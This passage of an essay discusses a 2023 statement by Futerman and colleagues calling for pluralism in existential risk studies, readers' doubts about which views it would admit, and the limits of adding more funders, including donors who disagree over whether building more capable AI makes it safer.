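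Part of the field has asked for a similar change. In *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman and colleagues, 2023), 18 researchers, seven of them at Oxford or Cambridge, call for a wider range of methods and moral views, and for a few funders to stop deciding which approaches get support. They admit this would take time and money, cause more conflict and make it harder to agree on priorities.

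Some readers of the statement doubted that the signatories wanted every kind of diversity. One asked, in effect, whether they would welcome supporters of Donald Trump, and suspected that they really wanted more left-wing environmentalists. Futerman and colleagues do not say which views should stay outside the field, though any funder has to decide that.

More funders would not fully solve the problem. Funders who share an outlook will probably reject the same researchers. If they disagree strongly, some will pay for work that others consider dangerous. For instance, a donor who believes that safer AI requires building more capable models would fund research that another donor wants to stop.
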